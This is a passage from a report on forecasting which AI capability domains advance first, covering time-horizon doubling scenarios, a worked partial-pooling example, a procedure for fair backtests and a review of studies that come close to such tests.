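|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 741 | 2.5 | Passed | 1.2 |
| Mathematics contests | 119 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Software | 137 | 7 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Computer use | 1.8 | 4 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Web navigation | 2.5 | 5 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Self-driving | 93 | 20 | 3.9 | 14.8 |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 | 6 | 4.0 | 7.3 |

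The order in which domains advance depends on the time horizon used as the standard. Software reaches an eight-hour horizon more than a year and a half before computer use does, but both reach 730 hours at the same time. Self-driving starts with a horizon 50 times as long as that of simulated robotics and ends with a much shorter one.

Hobbs and colleagues also consider three other scenarios, in which progress stops after one more doubling, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, or each takes 10% less time than the last. The choice of scenario can change the order in which domains reach 730 hours as well as the dates, because computer use needs about 15 doublings to get there and software needs only about eight. If progress speeds up, computer use reaches 730 hours in about 2.6 years and software in 3.4. If it slows down, software takes about 15 years and computer use about 50.

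The paper calls these projections illustrative and gives the scenarios no probabilities. Its software trend has already proved too slow. Doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached 12 hours around the start of 2027, but by METR's central estimate Claude Opus 4.6 reached that level in February 2026. Seven months is roughly the average since 2019, while the rates for most other domains come from shorter periods, so the comparison probably puts software too late in the order.

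### Combining a domain's own trend with the average

A domain's own trend can reveal that it is unusually fast or slow, but it may rest on only a few scores. The average trend across domains is steadier, but it may be wrong for any one of them. Partial pooling, a standard statistical method, combines the two:

pooled rate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × average rate, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here s is the typical error in the estimate of the domain's own rate, and τ is how much true rates typically differ between domains. The noisier the estimate, the more it moves towards the average.

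In this invented example, the average horizon doubles three times a year and τ is 1:

| Domain | Doublings needed | Own rate (error) | Pooled rate | Years, average rate | Years, own rate | Years, pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7 | 3.5 (0.25) | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Computer use | 10 | 6.0 (2.0) | 3.6 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Law | 5 | 1.0 (0.5) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 3.6 |

The average rate puts law first because it needs the fewest doublings. The separate trends put computer use first because they use its noisy rate without adjustment. Partial pooling puts coding first, followed by computer use and then law.

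The result depends on τ, which forecasters must estimate from only a few domains. Across the OECD's seven, rates vary from 0.6 to 4.8 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Some of that variation is measurement error, so τ is probably below 1.4. Pooling also reacts slowly when a domain truly diverges from the others. After AI's first big gains in research mathematics, a pooled forecast would have treated part of the jump as noise. Forecasters could reduce this problem by pooling only similar domains, such as those with easily checked answers, but they would have to choose the groups before seeing the results.

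### What would a fair backtest look like?

To test any of these methods on the order of advance, a researcher could do the following:

1. **Freeze the data.** Choose a past date and use only scores published by then. For an index that changes when new results arrive, use an archived copy. If a language model rates the tasks, its training data should also end before that date, or it may already know which tasks AI went on to master.
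2. **Fix the tasks.** Select them by a rule that doesn't depend on later results, such as every benchmark in use at the time on which AI was still below the standard. Set the standard for each task too.
3. **Forecast the order.** Have each method rank the whole list.
4. **Score the pairs.** Calculate concordance over all pairs in which AI has passed at least one task. If it has passed 8 of 20 tasks, 124 of the 190 pairs have an answer. The other 66 pairs stay out of the score because AI has passed neither task.
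5. **Compare with simple baselines.** Use a random order and a ranking by AI's score on the freeze date.

The list of tasks has to be fairly long. If AI eventually passes all 20 tasks, a random order has about a one in twenty chance of scoring above 0.63. With 50 tasks, that threshold falls to 0.58. These thresholds are too low if the list contains many similar tests, since one new model may pass ten mathematics benchmarks at once. Repeating the test from several freeze dates would show whether a method had just been lucky once.

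Choosing benchmarks afterwards can reverse the order in which domains appear to advance. Suppose there were ten tests each in mathematics and law in 2024, and by 2026 AI had passed six in mathematics and three in law. Researchers then replaced the six mathematics tests AI had passed with harder ones that it still failed, but kept the same law tests. Someone using the 2026 list would count three passes in law and none in mathematics, and might conclude that law had advanced first.

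Leaving out tests that researchers no longer run causes a similar problem. Developers often stop reporting a benchmark once models do well on it, so a study that requires recent scores will miss many of the benchmarks on which models succeeded early. This can happen quickly, as with the four-skill model's older question-answering tests, which have no scores from frontier models.

### Which studies come closest?

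Levermore's grading of the 2016 AI Impacts survey is close to the right kind of test, since the survey fixed its milestones years in advance. However, it tests expert judgment instead of a statistical method, and it doesn't compare the forecasts with a ranking of the milestones by AI's performance in 2016. Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 also used benchmarks fixed in advance, but it covered only one year and too few benchmarks to show much about the order of progress.

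Among statistical methods, Ruan and his coauthors came closest to testing forecasts made in advance, because they published their curves before some of the models they tested existed. But they needed each new model's scores on other benchmarks to make their predictions, and they measured the errors in predicted scores, not whether they had predicted the order in which capabilities would advance. Epoch AI's study of acceleration repeatedly made forecasts from past data alone, but only for overall measures of progress.

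*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds the same weakness in forecasts of when AI will match people at most work. The field has too few forecasts with known outcomes and too little independent checking of influential models. The paper recommends that institutions independent of AI companies compare predictions with results as they come in.

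The OECD's projections would be fairly easy to check this way because the starting levels and rates for all seven domains are already public. The check would have to use a score on each benchmark as its standard, since some benchmarks, such as OSWorld, have too few long tasks. Seven domains would give at most 21 pairs, which is enough to identify a very bad forecast but too few to show that a moderately good one did better than ranking the domains by current scores.
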